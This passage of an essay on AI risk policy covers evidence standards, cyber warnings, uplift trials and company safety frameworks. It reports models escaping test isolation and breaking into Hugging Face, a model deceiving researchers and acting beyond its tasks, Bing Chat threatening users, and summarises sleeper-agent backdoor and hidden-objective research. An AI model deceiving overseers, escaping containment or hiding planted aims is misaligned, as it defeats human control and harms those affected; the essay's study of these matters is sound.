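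A politician who pays for a defence early would like credit for it at the next election. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters give that credit in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which covers the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched each county's votes with federal spending there on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

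Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gave the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 on average. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government also spent far more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

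Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, which cost about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Some preparations, such as flood barriers, keep working after that. When they added up the savings in later cycles, reducing them each time for wear and interest, the total came to about $15 per dollar.

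The $7.37 figure has a large standard error, which implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next project may be less useful than the ones already built. Nobody can repeat the calculation for defences against an AI-enabled pandemic, because there is no record of damage to base it on. An advocate who promises $15 back for every dollar spent on AI defences is relying on an estimate for storms and floods.

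They also found that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, which complicates the story about short-sighted voters. Relief that paid for something shared, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Most AI defences are shared too, so they might win a politician no votes even after a disaster.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that political scientists have misjudged public support for prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, explaining the difference between prevention and relief and noting that more spending might mean higher taxes. Asked which should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% relief. The respondents then rated imaginary governors who were running for re-election. A governor gained 3.3 times as much support from increasing prevention as from increasing relief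 when both were funded by raising taxes and cutting other programmes.

People's survey answers may not match how they vote, so the researchers also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness, or 82%, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Eleven referendums is a small sample, but the results suggest that the public does care about prevention.

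Both studies can be right, because someone rating an imaginary governor knows exactly what the governor spent, whereas few people in a real election know who paid for a flood barrier. Everyone who gets a cheque after a storm notices it. Gilens and colleagues suspect that politicians get little credit for prevention because they publicise it so little, and that they do so because they misread their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* likewise reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. If this misreading is the problem, it is fairly easy to fix. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short argues that officials should feel emboldened to spend more on prevention.

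Gailmard and Patty (2019) are less hopeful in *Preventing Prevention*. In their mathematical model, where only politicians know their own motives, fully rational voters keep re-electing politicians they are certain spend too little on prevention. Better publicity would not obviously help, because these voters already know about the underspending.

The surveys asked about natural and public health disasters, which everyone has heard of, and some of the referendums came soon after a disaster. People may be less willing to pay for protection from something that has never hurt anyone. But Gilens and colleagues found that respondents who had been through a disaster were no more supportive of prevention than the rest. Politicians who wait for victims before asking for money may therefore gain little support by waiting.

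### How much proof to ask for

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful AI models. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Several of the state's members of Congress had already written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. This was true, as it is of any unprecedented harm before it happens.

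*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that acts only on strong evidence will neglect some harms, however bad they might be. Evidence is easiest to collect about harms that are simple to measure, that companies are willing to disclose and that have already happened. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outsiders could learn little from it. A record of success can also make people too confident, as it did the engineers of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which blew up on its tenth launch after nine successful ones.

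Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have called for more evidence in order to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They print these lines and one from the letter to Newsom without names, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

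Tobacco is a weaker parallel than it looks, because by 1965 smoking had killed a great many people and the US surgeon general had said in 1964 that it causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, while people who doubt AI catastrophe can fairly say that there is no such evidence yet. Global warming is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted much of the damage before they could detect it. Both cases show that people can say "we need more evidence" either because they believe it or because they want to delay action, but neither case shows that AI is dangerous.

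Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

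Casper and colleagues argue that such rules should be compulsory, partly because lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible danger may turn up in court. A company that isn't obliged to write its risks down therefore has a reason not to. Developers may object that the paperwork will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that stricter rules were needed.

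Casper and colleagues wrote partly in reply to the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who had argued in 2024 that any policy that involves a heavy commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. They complain that five of the 17 had ties to AI businesses that the article did not list. A later note acknowledged that several had other affiliations, without naming them. The two groups now agree on more than that exchange suggests. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group made their own case that policy should help produce evidence faster. They want companies to test models before release with outside help, publish more about their safety practices and track what happens after release. They also want legal protection for researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, which most companies' terms of service forbid.

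Bommasani's group puts more weight on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to restrict AI. It matters less for defences such as more secure software, which would be worth having anyway, and the group supports strengthening such defences.

Some critics reject acting on limited evidence. They argue that a study with serious errors or a statistically insignificant result is no evidence at all, and that a government relying on such a study is practising pseudoscience. If weak evidence counts, they say, creationists can claim to have some too, and anyone can demand expensive action by attaching a flimsy argument to an enormous harm.

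They are right about studies with fatal errors. Such a study would probably have come out the same way whether or not the danger was real, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. But a small, careful study whose result is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't should raise an estimate of 1% to about 2%. Whether this modest change matters depends on what the government is considering.

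Suppose a measure does net harm L if the danger is imaginary and net good G if it is real. It is worth taking when the chance that the danger is real is greater than

L / (L + G)

In an invented example, a reporting rule would waste $1 billion if the danger is imaginary and save $99 billion if it is real. A ban would also save $99 billion if the danger is real, but would waste $50 billion if the danger is imaginary.

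| Measure | Harm if the danger is imaginary | Good if it is real | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $1bn | $99bn | 1% |
| Ban | $50bn | $99bn | 34% |

An official who starts at 1% is undecided about the reporting rule, and the small study is enough to settle the matter, but it adds almost nothing to the case for the ban. So a single standard of proof for all AI policy makes little sense, and the critics' worry about flimsy arguments applies mainly to measures like the ban. The problem with a reporting rule is that reports don't stop anything by themselves. If the defence takes five years to build, evidence that it is needed may arrive too late to build it in time.

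### Thirty years of cyber catastrophe

Warnings about new kinds of disaster sometimes come true. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) gives two examples. Geologists were fairly confident that Mount St. Helens, in Washington State, would erupt after more than a century of quiet. And months before September 11, 2001, the FBI had enough information to work out that terrorists were training for attacks with aircraft. But people remember these warnings because the disasters followed, and a fair count would include the warnings that came to nothing.

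In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for the news outlet Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months. The companies prepared mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. The executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe.

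An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company works through a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Sean Lawson, who writes the newsletter AI with Footnotes, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same failed script for thirty years. In his account, experts present a catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic. They predict that the federal government will act only after the catastrophe, unless fear of it prompts action sooner. Journalists then treat the worry of serious people as evidence that the danger is real.

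"The Day After" was the title of a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. The research organisation RAND later used the name for a type of planning exercise, and in 1996 published one in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response. RAND has since turned to AI, and *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a "day after" exercise about a robot insurgency.

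Lawson argues that many exercises work as marketing, aimed at lawmakers and built around a story that suits whoever pays for the exercise, and that they often backfire. He doesn't object to planning, and he accepts that some exercises are serious research.

His history is a good reason for suspicion, but it can't show that the current warning is wrong. Even thirty years without an incident would leave an upper bound of about 9.5% on the annual risk.

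Even a useful warning system can produce a long run of false alarms if the disaster is rare. Suppose a disaster happens in 2% of years, and experts give a warning before 90% of the disasters but also in 30% of the quiet years. Only about 6% of their warnings will come true. People will get tired of these experts, but a disaster is still about three times as likely in a year with a warning as in an average year, and that could easily justify a cheap precaution.

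If the experts give a warning every year, though, the chance after a warning is still 2%, and nobody has learned anything. A warning is informative only if the people giving it would have kept quiet had the evidence been different. This is the strongest reading of Lawson's criticism.

Too much alarm can also hinder defence. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) found that many security chiefs at large companies had bigger budgets for dealing with AI-powered attacks, but faced so many decisions that they were stuck. They had attention and money but needed somebody to tell them which threat to deal with first, and a general prediction of disaster doesn't do that.

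### Checking a warning before the event

A good warning explains how the harm would happen. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained that a single person can use AI to run hacking campaigns that used to need whole teams, and that employees make this easier by connecting their own AI agents to company systems. Curi describes a similar case, in which a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of customers of South Korean banks.

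Turning off a country's water takes much more than stealing data, however. Attackers would also have to get from office computers into the equipment that runs the pumps, damage it or lock operators out, and keep it that way while engineers try to switch to manual control. Anyone who predicts such an outage should be able to explain how AI helps with each of those steps, because help with the break-in alone is only a reason to expect more break-ins.

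The explanation should also predict smaller events that people can look for first. For years experts had warned that AI models would carry out complicated, multi-step attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's models did so when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the attack took hours where a human hacker would have needed weeks, and that OpenAI noticed only after someone had told the FBI. The attack is the best answer to Lawson so far. Most of his thirty years passed before any machine could do such a thing, so the old record is now weaker evidence about the next few years.

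Signs must also be able to count against a warning. If AI-assisted break-ins multiply during 2027 but victims nearly always restore service within a day, people should worry less about a long blackout. Someone who would treat both many and few break-ins as proof of a coming catastrophe is following Lawson's script.

A prediction is also hard to test without a date. In February 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) reported that former officials and leading experts agreed a major AI-enabled attack "is coming". They gave no date, so no amount of waiting could disprove it. In August, more than 100 technology and financial companies signed an open letter about the threat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models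 Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, "in the months ahead". This timeframe makes the prediction easier to test, but almost any increase would satisfy it.

The insiders Curi interviewed were more precise, since their forecast of six to 12 months ends in October 2027. Even then, people may argue about what counts as a major event, and Curi doesn't report how confident the insiders were. Suppose they put the chance at 90%, a sceptic puts it at 5%, and a member of Congress thinks each view equally likely to be right. If the attack hasn't happened by the deadline, the member should give the insiders' view about a 10% chance, and if it has, about 95%. Without a deadline, the member would learn much less from a year without an attack.

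A warning is more useful with a date, but it doesn't need one. The geologists at Mount St. Helens couldn't say which day it would erupt, but they measured earthquakes and saw one side of the mountain swell by more than a metre a day, which was reason enough to keep people away. When the signs are weaker, as they are for most AI harms, a date matters more because people have fewer other ways to check the warning.

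AI companies may gain from having their warnings believed. They want to influence the laws that would follow a catastrophe, and some of them sell tools for defending against AI attacks. In the same week that the Hugging Face attack was in the news, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington arguing for the quick release of the company's latest model. But Curi expects a real disaster to turn an already wary public further against the companies and their leaders, and a company that only wanted to sell its products might prefer not to mention blackouts at all.

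A warning from someone with motives like these may be true or false, which is a reason to seek a second opinion from someone who doesn't share them. The same caution applies to reassurance, as the tobacco industry's record shows. When a company claims that its own model is dangerous or safe, the most useful second opinion comes from an outsider who has tested the model.

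## Testing for the danger and agreeing beforehand how to respond

An outsider who wants to check a company's warning needs evidence that is available before the harm occurs. This evidence comes from testing AI models, testing people who use them, and studying failures that stopped short of disaster. It is of little use unless somebody has to act on it, so developers have promised what they will do if a test reveals a danger.

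### What a model can do by itself

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs tasks related to a danger, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

A high score proves that the ability exists, at least under test conditions. Sometimes that is nearly all anyone needs to know, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that unreleased models found in 2026. A high score on written biology questions is less informative, because explaining why someone else's cells died is a different skill from keeping cells alive in a lab.

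When models did worse than experts on these written tests, a company could reasonably argue that the models would be little help with the real task. METR notes that models now beat experts on most of the tests, so the tests can no longer rule out the danger, though passing them doesn't establish it either.

A low score on a harder test may understate what a model can do. The testers may have given poor instructions, or a user may later connect the model to tools that make it more capable. The model may also have recognised the test, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release. A low score is most convincing when the testers have tried hard to raise it, for example by removing the model's safeguards and giving it extra training on the task.

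### Whether it helps a beginner

An uplift trial tests people instead, comparing those who have an AI model with those who have only the resources they could have used without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025.

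The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Then 77 of them, chosen at random, got access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked four hours a day for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory techniques, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

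The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that this result is only weak evidence that AI was no help. The 95% range runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The organisers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Someone who thought before the trial that a doubling and no effect were equally likely should therefore still give the doubling about a 40% chance. Someone who thought the same of a tripling should now give it about a 22% chance, because the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect that large.

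There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of participants grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

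Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the theory that beginners mainly lack hands-on skill that text can't easily teach. But the AI's mistakes also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks for a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because they had asked for the right pieces. Many had also asked for wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. The rate for people in general could be lower than that, since those who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The paper also found that models from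 2026 no longer make several of the earlier AI's mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

In computer-based trials, AI has already helped beginners solve biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked for up to 13 hours, and those with AI scored about four times as high on one of the tests as those without it. On several tests, they beat experts. The models often did better still when working alone, which suggests that people will get more out of the same models with practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such results directly with laboratory ones, and recommends measuring information-finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

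Participants in the Active Site trial also had an easier task than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. But 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and an attacker with more than eight weeks might learn to use the models better.

The trial also did not measure how much LLMs help experts. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help to experts matters more and will come first. A trained group may need only a little help to do something new, but testing this would require recruiting scarce specialists and giving them unsolved problems, under much tighter supervision.

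Even with these limits, the result was useful. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the group without AI to finish. The work was harder than they expected, with or without AI, which is a reason to lower estimates of the risk from beginners. METR reports that several people lowered theirs somewhat, which seems about right.

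The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which the companies launched four new leading models. METR's essay, by one of the trial's authors, proposes a new trial about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. If a trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on an open-weight one.

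### Models with a planted flaw

To study loss of control, researchers can deliberately train a model with bad aims to learn how it would behave and whether anyone would notice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit. One method penalised the models for bad behaviour that testers had provoked, but this taught them to recognise the cue more precisely, which made the habit harder to find.

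This shows that ordinary training might not remove such a habit if a model had one, but it doesn't show that a model would develop the habit without somebody planting it. A reassuring result would also be inconclusive, because a flaw that researchers add in a few days of training may be easier to remove than one that grew throughout a model's development.

Researchers can test the people and tools that look for flaws by planting a flaw in a model, because they then know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data, and failed. This is a fairly strong argument for giving outside testers more than chat access, although one planted aim is a small sample.

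### Counting near misses

Aviation investigators hear about many near misses because American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. Many would keep quiet if they expected to be punished, so the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reports it within ten days.

Nuclear regulators also estimate how close each event came to a serious accident. The same method could work for AI. Suppose a country records ten cases in a year in which someone with a serious plan to cause mass harm got past a model's safeguards, and investigators think the remaining obstacles had a 1% chance of failing each time. The expected number of catastrophes that year would be 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, even though none occurred. Each 1% estimate is still a judgement, but it is easier to argue about than a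 guess about the whole danger because it concerns a particular case with known details.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The break-in shows that a test for danger can itself be dangerous, and that models can escape from a test environment that a leading company thought adequate. It doesn't prove that they would resist being shut down, or that an escape from a better environment is likely.

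A low number of reports may mean that there were few near misses, or that companies didn't notice them or kept them to themselves. A rising number can be good news if it means that people have started reporting. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, calls for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. It also found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, a report could have helped the next company straight away, without new research.

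### One developer's promise, step by step

A trigger is a result or event, agreed beforehand, that obliges someone to act. Agreeing on it early lets people debate how much proof is enough before anyone has a product to launch. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical, and in 2026 a model called Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity.

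| Step | What the framework requires | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Name the ability | Cybersecurity is one of the abilities that OpenAI tracks | Astra made large advances in coding and hacking tasks |
| Test for it | OpenAI runs evaluations and consults experts | On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level |
| Compare with the threshold | Critical means that a model can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it at every stage | On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met it |
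| Apply the safeguard | At High, safeguards must be in place before release. At Critical, they must also be in place during development | OpenAI paused some internal activities, tightened security and expanded monitoring |

One encouraging aspect of the August announcement, as reported in *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), is that OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger instead of waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a firmer assessment 25 days later, and the company released the model that month. The safeguards required substantial computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

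The trigger came late, though, as OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its models broke into Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the break-in and the early Astra results as two separate signs of growing risk. A threshold set at the right level would have required better containment before July.

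Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that August. It had good reason to do so, because the break-in had exposed faults. But when a company changes its rules just as they begin to apply, outsiders can't easily judge whether it kept its promise.

### Two promises under pressure

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. It listed levels of ability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development and release if the safeguards weren't ready in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

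In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning in more detail. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies didn't, those companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger, since declaring that a model had reached the next level could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause.

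The promise had been weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second broadened the exception. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely still thought it had broken its promise, and some concluded that all AI companies' safety promises were worthless.

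Anthropic weakened its commitments but kept its existing safeguards, including filters and security measures against chemical and biological misuse, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

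The old policy did get some safeguards built, with considerable effort. But its promise to pause until safeguards were ready did not last, because the pause could have gone on indefinitely. Nobody knows how long some of the security Anthropic had in mind would take to develop.

In September, by contrast, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

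This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product after a bad test result. It is weaker evidence that triggers work, because outsiders can't check whether a company kept to a threshold unless it published the threshold beforehand. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have in a pause. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, it could go on developing a successor, and an unreliable assistant might have sold badly anyway. It would be harder to give up a model that behaves well and sells well but could help someone make a biological weapon.

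### What makes a trigger hold

A company that measures its own models has an interest in the result. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut a significant amount from the public version. OpenAI went further in one way in November 2026, when it brought in four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These rules matter because an assessor who can't publish bad news is a weak check on the company. But the assessors work there by invitation, so they still have less power than an inspector whom the company can't refuse.

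Someone can usually waive the trigger too. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those leaders. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

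Both companies therefore made their promises depend partly on their least careful competitor. A law that binds every company would remove that excuse, and Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for one.

Even a trigger that nobody can waive is useless if the safeguard takes too long to build. Suppose danger begins at a score of 80 on some test, models gain 5 points a month, and the safeguard takes six months to build. A trigger at 80 leaves people unprotected for six months. If the company tests only twice a year, a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The trigger has to be at

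danger level − monthly gain × (months between tests + months to build)

which is 80 − 5 × (6 + 6), or 20. Real scores jump when a new model arrives, so the margin may need to be larger still.

Many models that never become dangerous will reach a trigger set at 20, and no company would accept that trigger if it required a pause each time. METR therefore separates the question of when to start developing a safeguard from the question of when it has to be in reliable use. The low trigger then takes up only some engineers' time. Starting early also lets a company find out which harmless questions its filter blocks by mistake. The filters against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop, but companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

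### Testing a defence that nobody has attacked

Evidence about the defences is also lacking. Bengio and colleagues found that efforts to build resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm, were uneven and largely untested. Five months later, the Singapore Consensus made resilience a research area of its own because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A hospital may have backup generators, an emergency plan and a contract for extra fuel, but it can't be sure the generators will start unless it tests them.

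The cheapest check is an audit of whether an organisation does what its rules require, such as testing every model before release or servicing the generator every month. Anthropic has an outside party review each year whether it has followed its main procedures. A failed audit is a clear warning, but an organisation can pass one by following bad rules.

Simulated attacks test the defence itself and can reveal a weakness without a real attack. In 2024, a team led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA had shipped its disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. The FBI had approved the test. Failures like these are the most valuable results because a single one proves that a gap exists.

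Passing a test proves less than failing one. If a defence stops 30 simulated attacks out of 30, the method used earlier for clean years gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the share of similar attacks that could get through. An attacker with a 9.5% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The bound covers only attacks like those in the test. A filter that blocks every trick its designers thought of may still fail against one they didn't anticipate, so it helps to hire attackers who had no part in building it and let them choose their own methods.

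A drill tests people as well as equipment, and it can measure what planners would otherwise have to guess. It might show, for example, that engineers need six hours to restart a water plant by hand when the city's tanks hold only four hours of supply. But drills are usually scheduled, with the staff rested and the telephones working, while a real attack might hit several cities that are counting on the same spare parts and specialists. Passing a drill shows that the plan can work under the drill's conditions, which are more realistic when the drill is a surprise and key people or systems are missing.

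Loss of control is the hardest case to rehearse. A company can practise shutting down an ordinary model to find out whether staff know who has the authority and how long it takes, but this won't show what happens if the model tries to prevent the shutdown. Researchers could train a model to resist and run the drill on it in a well-isolated system. The drill would test staff only against the resistance the researchers had thought to train, and after July 2026 they would have to be very sure that the isolation would hold.

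## Learning from scientists who acted before the danger appeared

Trials and drills need something to test, such as a model, a filter or a backup generator, but people who act ten or twenty years ahead often have only a theory. A few scientists have been in that position, and their cases are the closest thing to a track record for early work on AI risk.

### A score for foresight

In *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for examples of people who had worked on a severe and complicated problem decades ahead. Ideally, other scientists had been mostly unconcerned, and the people working on the problem had no similar one to learn from and no way to tell whether their work was helping. Early work on AI risk seemed to have all of these features, which might make it unlikely to succeed.

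The researcher Rick Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each of roughly 20 cases and scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A case's overall score was the weighted average of those seven scores.

| Criterion | What earned a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the danger | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes along the way | 10 |
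| Complexity | The solution depended on a complicated prediction | 5 |
| Novelty | Solutions to older problems would not work | 3 |
| Severity | The danger was grave and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Most scientists were not worried | 2 |
| Specificity | The solution was useful for little else | 2 |

Timing makes up 45% of a case's total score. Korzekwa's formula gives 2.75 points for no notice, 7.1 for ten years and 9.6 for twenty. Acting twenty years ahead instead of ten therefore adds about 1.1 points to the total, roughly the gap between first and ninth place in the final ranking.

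An earlier study had covered the physicist Leó Szilárd's work on nuclear weapons in depth, and his score of 7.24 served as a benchmark. None of the new cases scored as high, and the average was 5.6. Korzekwa found no clear example of prescient action, but thought further study might show that six cases qualified, including antibiotic resistance, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a fungus that threatens the world's export bananas, and post-quantum cryptography. Some well-known figures scored low, including Clair Patterson, who campaigned against leaded petrol and scored 3.74 because the lead was already in the air.

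Korzekwa calls the ratings highly subjective. Each case also got a low and a high estimate, and the high was on average 80% above the low. With a few more hours of research, more than half the cases might have scored higher than Szilárd's.

The cases averaged only 3.8 out of 10 for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7, so people nearly always had some way to learn as they went. People preparing for a storm like Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes. Switzerland built its National Redoubt, a system of mountain defences, while watching which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

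AI Impacts offers two readings of this. Perhaps feedback is common and people working on AI will get it too, or perhaps AI is unusual because people may have only one chance to get control of a very capable system right. The survey can't show which is correct, and each may be true of a different part of the problem. Researchers get plenty of feedback on how today's models misbehave, and OpenAI learned a good deal from its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody has had any feedback on whether a method of control would work on a system able to defeat it. Efforts without feedback may also have been common but ended early, leaving little for a 30-minute search to find.

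### Szilárd and nuclear secrecy

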